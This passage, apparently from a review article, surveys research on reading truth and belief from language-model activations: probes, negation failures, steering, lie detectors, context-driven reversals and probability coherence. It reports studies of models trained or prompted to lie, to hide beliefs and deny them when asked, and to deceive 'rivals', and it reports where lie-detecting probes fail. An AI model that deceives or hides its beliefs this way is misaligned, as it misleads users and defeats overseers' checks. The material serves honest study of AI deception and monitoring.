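| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
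| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method can find a direction without identifying which end of it is "true". Someone has to decide that afterwards. The third row shows why the outputs can't serve as degrees of belief. Even if the model were 60 per cent confident, the probe could reduce its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01.

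Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent, slightly better than the models' own answers. But only one of the models they tested, GPT-J, was of the type now used in chatbots, and their accuracy on it was 62 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the loss doesn't measure truth, so a probe can score well by using any feature that flips when a sentence is negated. A probe that detects the word "not" could give 0.9 to every plain statement and 0.1 to every negation, for a loss of 0.01 on each pair. If half the plain statements are false, it gets half the pairs wrong. Burns and colleagues prevented this by subtracting the average activation of the plain statements from each plain statement, and likewise for the negations. But the subtraction doesn't remove every feature that flips within pairs and is unrelated to truth. For example, a feature could be high for plain statements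 about Europe and negated statements about Asia, and low for the other two groups. On a list divided equally between the continents, this feature has the same average for plain and negated statements, so the subtraction doesn't remove it.

### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds of probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes of Azaria and Mitchell's type did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the un-negated versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

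The label-free probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 in their linear form, lower than the 0.01 in the worked example. Their accuracy was only 53 to 56 per cent, so the features they learned had almost no relation to truth even though they satisfied the loss almost perfectly.

A probe that had found nothing would score about 50 per cent, so a score below chance suggests that these probes detected something. They may have detected whether the parts of a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so such a probe would label both sentences true and consistently get the second one wrong.

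Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) had more success using activations that they had first shown to influence the model's output. They found truth directions in them that worked across subjects and several sentence structures, although negation could still shift these directions. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) then proposed that models have two such directions, one that separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they are negated, and one that reverses when a sentence is negated.

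With a little notation, this explains how a probe can go from excellent to worse than useless. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. If a probe picks up a mixture of the two directions, its score is

*gτ* + *kτs*.

The score is (*g* + *k*)*τ* for plain sentences and (*g* − *k*)*τ* for negated ones. If *g* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.4, true plain sentences score 0.5, but true negated sentences score −0.3. Someone who tested only plain sentences would miss this change of sign.

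Poulis and colleagues found that the mixture depends on the layer. They measured performance by AUROC, another name for the concordance index that Smolin and Wilder used. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain sentences about cities were almost perfect on such sentences, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. By the middle layers, they did well on both.

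At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which uses both directions, identified clear truths and falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the pair of directions is an intermediate stage in the model's computation of whether a sentence is true.

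Their result supports the idea of a truth direction in that model, but it can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers, where on this account the problem should have disappeared. Levinstein and Herrmann also used an older model and more flexible probes, and either difference could help explain the failures.

### How a truth direction could arise

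If falsehoods tend to occur together, a model can predict text better by noticing them. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how much better, for text in which a proportion *ρ* of the passages are entirely correct and the rest are random. With many possible answers, knowing which kind of passage it is reading saves a model up to

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits each time it predicts a second fact. The saving is one bit when half the passages are correct and only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Small transformers learned a truth direction in the second case too, and even at 99.9 per cent, though it took them longer.

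They also showed how a network with one layer can compute such a direction. When the network reads "France", it subtracts a vector for France from the running total and adds one for the answer it expects, Paris. When it reads an answer, it does the reverse: it subtracts the vector for that answer and adds one for the country the answer belongs to. If the answer is "Paris", everything cancels. If it is "Rome", the network is left with

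− France + Italy + Paris − Rome.

Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, so false statements leave a longer remainder than true ones. The remainder points a different way for each falsehood, so the false statements surround the true ones and no single straight cut separates them. There is no truth direction until the network rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, which makes such a cut possible. Suppose every statement also has a component of length 1 in some common direction. For a true statement, that component is the entire vector, and rescaling to length 1 leaves it unchanged. For a false one, the whole vector has length √(1 + 4), or 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the common component to 0.45. A probe can then separate true from false statements using that component alone. The rescaling also makes the network's next prediction less confident after a falsehood,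 which produces the saving. In the trained networks, probes could separate true from false only after the rescaling.

Larger models are much more complex, and Ravfogel and colleagues regard this as one of several possible mechanisms. But it fits the earlier findings well. A mechanism that checks whether "Paris" is the expected partner of "France" would respond the same way whether or not the sentence contained "not", so the model would need further steps to handle negation.

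### What else a probe could have found

A flexible probe might succeed by computing the answers itself from other information in the activations. Researchers test for this with *control tasks*, in which they train the same probe on labels that carry no information and check that it fails. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that combined activations from many tokens of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 87.98 per cent of multiple-choice answers right. An identical probe trained on random labels got 28.24 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. A linear probe trained on the real labels got only 31.85 per cent, so a simple probe can miss information that a more complicated one finds.

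This comparison can't rule out a probe that solves the questions by itself, because no probe can predict random labels for questions it has never seen. A useful additional check is to test classifiers that don't use the model's activations. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) did this for probes that separate coherent statements from incoherent ones, such as paradoxes. Classifiers that used only the number of tokens, the words or short strings of letters scored between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The study also kept each statement and its variants together, so that no probe was trained on one version and tested on another. In 1,999 trials with shuffled labels, no probe matched the one trained on the real labels.

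Controls like these can show that a model's activations contain information that separates the two lists, but not what that information is about. A probe is trained to reproduce labels that people wrote, so if the labellers share a mistake, the most successful probe will reproduce it.

A probe may also detect plausibility. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset in which the task is to tell likely continuations of a text from unlikely ones, with no facts involved. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on that dataset and applied them to true and false statements. Probes built from a particular summary of the network's computation transferred better than probes built from ordinary activations, and the paper concludes that the summary captures the act of producing a true statement. Another explanation is that the true statements in these datasets are also the likely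 ones. Distinguishing truth from plausibility requires testing the probes on true statements that sound implausible and false statements that sound plausible.

Finally, a direction can represent someone else's belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* gave models stories in which a character is missing some information. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and an all-knowing observer's belief from the activations. A model needs to represent the character's belief to continue the story, but it doesn't hold that mistaken belief itself.

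### One truth direction or several?

Ying and colleagues tested how well a truth direction for one kind of truth carries over to others. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in ethics and in fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

Comparing the directions of probes can be misleading. For example, two probes with directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, but they give identical readings if the activations vary only in the first number. Something like this happens in practice, because the activations in the study varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The angle between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a measure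 that ignored the unused dimensions explained 98 per cent.

Probes trained on ordinary facts failed almost completely (AUROC about 0.55) on falsehoods in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. To separate the two, they trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked for one kind of statement and were nearly useless for the rest.

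A general direction can exist even if the model has no general representation of truth. If a model represented truth about cities with one number and truth about arithmetic with another, a probe that added the two would work on both subjects, even though the model never combined them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Truth directions also weaken when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these claims, probes trained on a two-city version, which requires no real counting, had an AUROC of 0.57, while probes trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes worked well on sums with one operation but much less well on sums with two or three. The researchers didn't check whether the model could judge these statements correctly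 when asked. If it couldn't without writing out the steps, there may have been no belief for the probe to find.

### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a model uses the information decoded from its activations, which decoding alone can't do. If adding the truth direction to the activations changes the model's output, something later in the network responds to that direction. The natural comparison is a random direction of the same size. In the study of characters' beliefs, steering along the decoded directions changed how well the models reasoned about the stories, while steering along random directions had a negligible effect.

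Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B while it completed facts after a run of false sentences, which normally make the right answer less likely. Adding the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the right answer again, so the direction affects the model's output. Steering may have strengthened the model's belief in the fact, or it may have led the model to treat the text as coming from a reliable source. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a general account that favours the second explanation. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief about a hidden concept, such as the reliability of a source. On this account, steering would raise the probability the model gives to the source being reliable, without changing what it predicts a reliable or an unreliable source would write.

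The size of the push also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the average difference between the activations for true and false statements. If false statements are at 0 and true ones at 1, this moves a false statement to 3, beyond where true statements normally lie. The experiment therefore shows how the model responds to an activation it may never produce on its own.

Ying and colleagues found that the best direction for reading truth from a model's activations is not always the best for steering its answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and they mostly strengthened a preference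 the model already had. The general direction also included information about agreeing with users, which is irrelevant to these questions and may have caused the decrease.

Changing a model's activations along the general truth direction affects how it treats every statement, so it can't show that the model uses one particular belief. Changing only its belief that Paris is the capital of France should change its directions for reaching the French capital by train and its response to "Paris is not the capital of France," but not its response to "Rome is the capital of Italy."

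### Testing all four criteria together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models for accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves its own selection of information between positions. The residual stream combines everything the model has computed so far, so finding a truth direction in a single head is more specific and suggests which part of the network carries the information.

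Accuracy was strong in large models, where the probes clearly distinguished true statements from false ones. The models also met the criterion of use, because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data. Training on diverse statements produced directions that stayed consistent across subjects, as Ying and colleagues also found when they trained on everything at once.

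Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They measured it partly with calibrated probes, whose outputs they had adjusted so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements rated 0.8 are true. Calibration corrects for the arbitrary size of *w*, but it matches the outputs to how often the statements are true, not to how confident the model is. The moderate result could therefore mean that the model's degrees of belief aren't fully coherent, or that the probe measures them imprecisely.

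The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models under some standard philosophical accounts. One is minimal functionalism, under which a state is a belief if it plays roughly the right role in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of.

This is the most complete case so far that something in a model's activations deserves to be called a belief. It would be stronger if a single direction met all four criteria. That can't be assumed, because in Ying and colleagues' experiment the direction that identified truth in the widest range of cases made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Probing attention heads one at a time also risks choosing a head that did well by luck, because a large model has a thousand or more. Even if none of a thousand heads carried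 any information, the best of them would classify about 66 of 100 test statements correctly. Researchers therefore have to choose the head using one set of statements and test it on another.

### Probes as lie detectors

If probes can read beliefs, they should be able to detect when a model says something it believes is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. They first prompted 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They compared a linear probe from earlier work, a new probe that reads the activations after a follow-up question about lying, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's replies to further questions, and a second language model that reads the first model's written reasoning. All four detected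 lies better in more capable models.

The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed that the user was a woman. It reasoned about this and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On lies like this, the earlier probe and the probability classifier had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance, while the new probe reached 0.65. On prompted lies, the three methods had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85.

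The earlier probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a lie. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

Lie detectors made by fine-tuning a model can, like probes, learn something narrower than lying. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface. For example, training on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures with text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess.

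Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the tests. A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of models trained to deceive. They therefore verified their own models' beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. The fourth detector, which also reads that reasoning, did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appear in their reasoning. To test a detector of hidden beliefs, they needed another way to identify those beliefs, and theirs works only when a model writes them down.

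## Does a truth probe keep its meaning when the context changes?

Researchers usually train truth probes on isolated statements but want to use them in long conversations, where the context could change what a probe measures. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gave early evidence of this problem by applying three probing methods to four models. The probes' readings changed when earlier text supported or contradicted a statement, as they should, but they also changed considerably when the earlier text was irrelevant to the statement.

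When a truth probe's output changes for no good reason, either the model's belief is unstable or the probe is no longer measuring it. The output alone doesn't show which.

### A factuality direction in Gemma 3

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer. This made "yes" correct as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". The researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand.

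The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would never give. They then trained a logistic regression to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and called the resulting direction "factuality".

To summarise the readings, they defined a *margin score*:

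margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)].

Here *φ* is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, *a*⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose that on the question about sound, "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, because the margin depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores instead become −1 for "no" and 2 for "yes", the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

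### Opposite day

The researchers first trained the probe on questions with no other context, then tested it after a short scripted exchange in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, then gives two false answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The announcement and the model's agreement greatly reduced the gap between the probe's scores for correct and incorrect answers to new questions. After the two false answers, the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A direction trained on ethical questions reversed in the same way.

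The probe had probably learned to detect the answer Gemma was supposed to give, and Gemma presumably did not come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum. In ordinary conversation, the answer the model is supposed to give is also the true one, so the probe could not have learned to tell them apart from its training data.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer therefore always match for allies and always differ for rivals. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play this game by rewarding it for deceiving rivals. In conversations with rivals, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted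 to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth, so the truth was still readable from the activations. However, this second probe may have detected only a copy of the bit in the prompt, which needn't be a belief.

Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts, so that a probe that followed the required answer would get many of its training examples wrong. They used this more robust probe for their main experiments.

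### What changes over a conversation

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they tested the probe on general facts and on questions about the conversation's topic.

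The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers about general facts, but its readings reversed on the conversation's topic, where the margin became negative in both conversations. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers, measured separately, changed in much the same way.

| Questions | No context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
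| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness results are harder to interpret. The researchers counted the model's denial of conscious experiences as factual, but whether it has them is disputed. The word "you" may also refer to the character being played by the end of a role play, and if that character is a conscious machine, "yes" is the right answer. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

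The contrast between general facts and the topic is also partly due to how the researchers chose which layer to probe. They picked one where the probe worked well on general questions, including after the conversations they were going to study, so it isn't surprising that those readings held up. But this choice doesn't explain the reversal on the topic, because the results had the same ordering in every layer where factuality could be read reliably, starting about a third of the way through the network.

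### Replays, arguments and stories

Gemma had not written the replies attributed to it in the replayed conversations, so the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies. They kept the user's side as close to the original as they could. The readings reversed in a similar way, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the earlier replies.

They also replayed a script, written by a language model, in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, they added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the readings much of the way back, though the margin stayed negative. It also unexpectedly reduced the margin for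 general facts, while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at about 95 per cent.

Explicit fiction changed the readings far less than the conversations did. When the model's earlier reply was a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more.

The reversals were slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may have changed little because it is worse at using its context, rather than because its beliefs are more stable. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but its answers about consciousness were near chance even without any context, so the longer tests had no reliable baseline.

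Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, did no better. The researchers trained 100 probes this way and kept the 70 that classified at least 90 per cent of general facts correctly without context. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general facts.

Finally, the researchers steered Gemma using a direction that predicted, just before the answer, whether "yes" was correct. With no context, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the effect never reversed. So a steering test in one context can't establish what a direction does in another.

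### Did the belief change, or the role, or neither?

The reversal could mean that Gemma's belief changed, that the model adopted a role with different beliefs, or that the probe never measured belief.

A change of belief would explain why the answers and the readings moved together, and why general facts were mostly unaffected. But in the scripted argument between two models, the readings reverse each time the speaker changes, even though the script gives Gemma no new evidence at those points. If the readings show what Gemma believes about its own consciousness, that belief is too unstable to explain much.

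A change of role fits the argument better, and it also fits the weak effect of stories, in which the model is an author rather than a character. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation. They think the similar results for live and replayed conversations also fit it, since a model can continue a role whether or not it wrote the earlier lines. (What it would mean for a role to have beliefs is a separate question.)

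Under the role explanation, the probe could be measuring either the character's beliefs or which answer best fits the conversation. The opposite-day training makes it unlikely that the probe's output just reflects instructions to lie, but the probe could still be detecting some other property that usually coincides with truth.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several such properties. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They then placed a true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that Cooney and colleagues had based on a follow-up question about lying fell from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328.

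Another test paired a correct answer that broke the prompt's instructions with a wrong answer that followed them. For example, a prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they were partly detecting compliance with instructions.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on plain facts, negated facts, and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. On the characters' answers it scored 0.976 for Llama and at least 0.900 for every model, even when the true and false answers followed the same prompt. So at least some information about truth survives in Gemma 3 27B while it plays a character who denies the facts.

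This is difficult to reconcile with the reversals in the chakra conversation, because both teams used the same model and trained their probes on facts for which the context demanded false answers. But von Klinski and colleagues used a single prompt and question instead of a long conversation, read the activations at the end of the reply rather than at the word "yes" or "no", and asked about different facts. Testing their probe on the chakra conversation would help show which of these differences explains the conflicting results. If it still identified the correct answers, the reversal would be specific to the other probe. If it also reversed, that would be better evidence that long conversations change how the model represents the topic.

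Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that truth readings mostly stay the same during role play. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play historical figures and measured how the models represented false claims that the figures would have accepted. For Darwin, one was that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Prompting and examples reliably changed what the models said but barely changed the probes' truth scores for these claims. The result was much the same when the claims appeared in the model's own turn instead of the user's. Like the characters in the previous study, these personas came mostly from brief set-ups, so the results don't show what happens over a long conversation.

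Other experiments give more reason to suspect the probe. In Jayabahu's game, two probes were each perfect on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the probe refitted to the new prompt had an AUROC of 0.080, while the one fitted to an earlier prompt had an AUROC of 0.986. The model's weights and activations were identical for both, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern across kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on what they call expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, although their general probe worked on both.

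A frozen probe might also follow whichever answer the model currently gives. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5 7B's first answers and left it unchanged as the conversation continued. When the user asked the model to answer again, the probe's readings rose for 79 of the 80 questions on which the model kept a wrong answer. They also rose when the model switched to a correct answer supplied by the user. A measure of truth should not rise when the model repeats a wrong answer. The pattern had some support in Llama 3 8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it may not apply to Gemma.

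Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only a few concepts and, because each conversation needed its own questions, only a few conversations. They read the main activations after the answer had appeared, so these readings can't show what caused Gemma to choose an answer. The steering tests used a different direction at an earlier position, so they don't show this either. Asking the question may have changed the role Gemma was playing. The researchers also didn't identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

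A change of role best explains the swings during the argument, but that explanation still leaves room for doubts about the probe. If the probe measures what the current character would call true, it can work exactly as trained and still give no information about what Gemma would say outside the role.

### Moving the boundary

Researchers can also change which statements they label as true for a probe, instead of changing the conversation. The P-StaT framework (Perturbation Stability of Truth) does this with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. The tests covered 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and used statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean.

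Some of the "neither" statements come from fiction, such as one placing the cartoon town of Quahog in Rhode Island. Others are synthetic and use names that a program invented and the researchers checked against real ones. The models are much less familiar with the synthetic names. Llama 3.3 70B gave the key words an average probability of 0.25 in true statements about cities, 0.18 in fictional ones and 0.02 in synthetic ones.

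The researchers first train a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabel one group of "neither" statements as true, retrain the probe, and count the actually true statements that it no longer classifies as true. They call each of these a *retraction*. As a control, they also add random activations labelled as true. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all true test statements, pooled across the models.

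| Added to the "true" class | Cities | Drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements modelled on real ones | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Synthetic statements modelled on fictional ones | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Fictional statements | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Random activations | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In these figures, unfamiliar synthetic statements are clearly more disruptive than fictional ones only for drugs. For cities, fictional statements are more disruptive. Random activations are about as disruptive as synthetic statements for drugs and nearly as disruptive for word definitions. An earlier version of the study, with 16 models, reported a much larger effect, with synthetic statements causing retractions for 32.7 per cent of true word definitions.

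The stronger evidence about familiarity comes from prompts. The researchers gave the models a list of up to 100 statements presented as true, including the relabelled ones, and asked them to judge real statements. The models often abandoned more than half of the truths they had accepted without the list, and synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones. This ordering stayed much the same when the list had 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline was a list of real truths instead of no list.

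The developers suggest that a model recognises fiction as a separate category but has no such category for claims about things it has never encountered. In the earlier version, fictional statements formed a distinct cluster in the activations, while synthetic ones lay closer to real statements. A boundary that has to include the synthetic statements may therefore cut through the real ones. The effect of prompts could have another explanation. A list that presents dozens of unknown cities as real looks unreliable, so the model might be adapting to the list's source, as with the schoolboy's list of capitals, without changing its own beliefs.

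Weak or ambiguous beliefs seem to be the most vulnerable. The retracted statements often involved ambiguous place names such as Lima (also a city in Ohio), treatments that were nearly correct, or rare words such as "nard" and "rooftree". Rare or archaic words appeared among the retractions in 19 of the 21 models. Such statements probably lie near the boundary between true and false, where a small shift can change their classification.

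Retraining a probe doesn't change the model. Each statement produces the same activations before and after the relabelling, so a retraction can't show that the model's beliefs have changed. At most, it shows that the activations for that truth are close to those for statements on the other side of the probe's boundary. The result also depends heavily on the type of probe. When the researchers added random activations to the word definitions, their main probe retracted 3.9 per cent of the truths, but one based on the difference between average activations retracted 73.3 per cent. They attribute the higher rate to the second probe's sensitivity to averages and don't count it as instability in the models.

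The retractions caused by prompts are real changes in what the models say, so they are better evidence of instability than shifts in a retrained probe's boundary. To find out whether an internal belief also changes, researchers have to keep the probe fixed while they change the context. They also need an independent check that the probe still measures the same thing in the new context.

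## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

If a model's answers all come from one belief state, the probabilities it gives should obey the rules of probability. Researchers can test this coherence without a probe or knowledge of the right answers. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 in one conversation and gives its negation 0.4 in another. These add up to 1.1, but in a single distribution they would add up to 1.

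The traditional argument against holding such a pair of probabilities is that it guarantees a loss. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the statement is true and another pays a dollar if it is false. An agent with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 would consider 70 cents a fair price for the first ticket and 40 cents for the second. It would pay $1.10 for both and get back $1 whatever happened. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, a bettor could profit by buying both tickets from the agent. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

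Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some single distribution contains them all (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). A model that passes this check can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of tickets. In the example this is 5 cents, from a 50-cent ticket on each side. The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence, since lowering both by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them fit, and no smaller adjustment would. So if both answers express one belief, at least one of them differs from it by 5 percentage points or more.

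Coherence doesn't require accuracy. A forecaster who was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent.

### People are incoherent too

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked separately about each event, about both together, about either, and so on. For any two events A and B,

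P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers often broke rules like this one, though larger models made smaller errors. The errors grew as added terms outnumbered subtracted ones by more, and psychologists find the same pattern in people.

One explanation of the human pattern, the *Bayesian Sampler*, assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability *θ* but reports it imperfectly. The person imagines *N* cases, counts how many fit, and combines the count with a prior that pulls the answer towards one half. The average answer is

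(*Nθ* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the prior. If *N* is 10 and *β* is 1, every answer includes an extra 1/12. In the rule above, two added answers and one subtracted answer leave a total of 1/12, or 0.083, instead of 0. An agent with coherent beliefs can therefore give incoherent answers.

This supports the objection that people are incoherent too and still have beliefs. Yamin and colleagues likewise accept that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully fit together.

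However, the sampler is only one possible explanation of the models' answers. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show a similar pattern. If the models worked like the sampler, their answers for a statement and its negation would also add up to 1 on average, because the prior would raise one by as much as it lowered the other. Some models' answers don't add up to 1 even on average.

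*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 such pairs, asking, for example, whether one sentence follows from another and whether it does not. When the researchers took the probability of "yes" from Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities, the sum for each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. The sum was usually below 1, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the average difference was 0.122. The weights were the same both times, so a good part of the incoherence depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. The paper also cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied this rule almost perfectly.

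The objection is right that a believer needn't be perfectly coherent, but the larger a model's inconsistencies are, the less precisely we can say what it believes. A model whose probabilities are inconsistent by two percentage points can still have a fairly precise degree of belief. But if a model rejects both a statement and its negation, we can't tell from those answers which one it believes.

### Asking in separate conversations

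Andrews recommends testing coherence within one role, since it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree when it plays different characters. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this by starting every conversation with the same instruction to act as an expert predictor. They wrote 30 sets of linked questions about future events and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Ten sets tested whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, ten whether a more demanding event ever gets a higher probability than a less demanding one, and ten whether two wordings of the same event get the same probability.

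When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. These are some of Gemini's answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Guaranteed loss on one-dollar tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% | 23 cents |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | 20 cents |
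| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 7 cents |

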